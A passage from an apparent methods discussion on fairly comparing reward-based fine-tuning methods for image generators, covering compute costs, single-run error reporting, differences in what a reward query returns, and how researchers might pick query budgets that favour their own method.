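**Some teams can't afford this protocol.** The invented example needs only ten full runs, because saved checkpoints cover the smaller budgets. Those runs take 5 × (160 + 400) = 2,800 GPU-hours, or $5,600 at $2 an hour, before tuning. The 1,600 human choices would add $960 at 60 cents each, the rate paid per annotation in GenEval's original study. *ORCA* estimates errors from one run of each configuration because each retraining would have taken one or two days on four A100 GPUs.

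To save compute, it is often better to use a smaller model than to train each method only once. Hu and colleagues' runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 17 GPU-hours each, so three methods with three seeds took roughly 150. However, a ranking on a small model may not hold on a large one. A team that can train each method only once should still publish the paired error across prompts and state that it covers one run.

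**The methods use the reward differently.** Some get a gradient from each query and others get only a number, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two. Backpropagation methods may also differ in what they score. According to *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, LeapAlign scores the image that the sampler produced, while ReFL scores an estimate of it.

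An equal-query comparison is still useful to someone who has a differentiable reward and wants the best generator from it, but it provides little evidence about training with a human judge or GenEval's detector. A report of the results should therefore state what each query returns and separately compare the methods that need only a number from each query.

**The researcher can choose budgets that favour one side.** In the invented example, a paper from A's developers could stop at 80,000 queries, and one from B's could report scores only at 320,000. Both papers would be accurate and use equal budgets. Fixing the budgets before the first run helps, but the developers may already know from trial runs which budgets suit their method. A stronger safeguard is to include the budget at which the rival method's own paper reports its main result, and to publish the scores at every checkpoint so that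 readers can choose their own budget.
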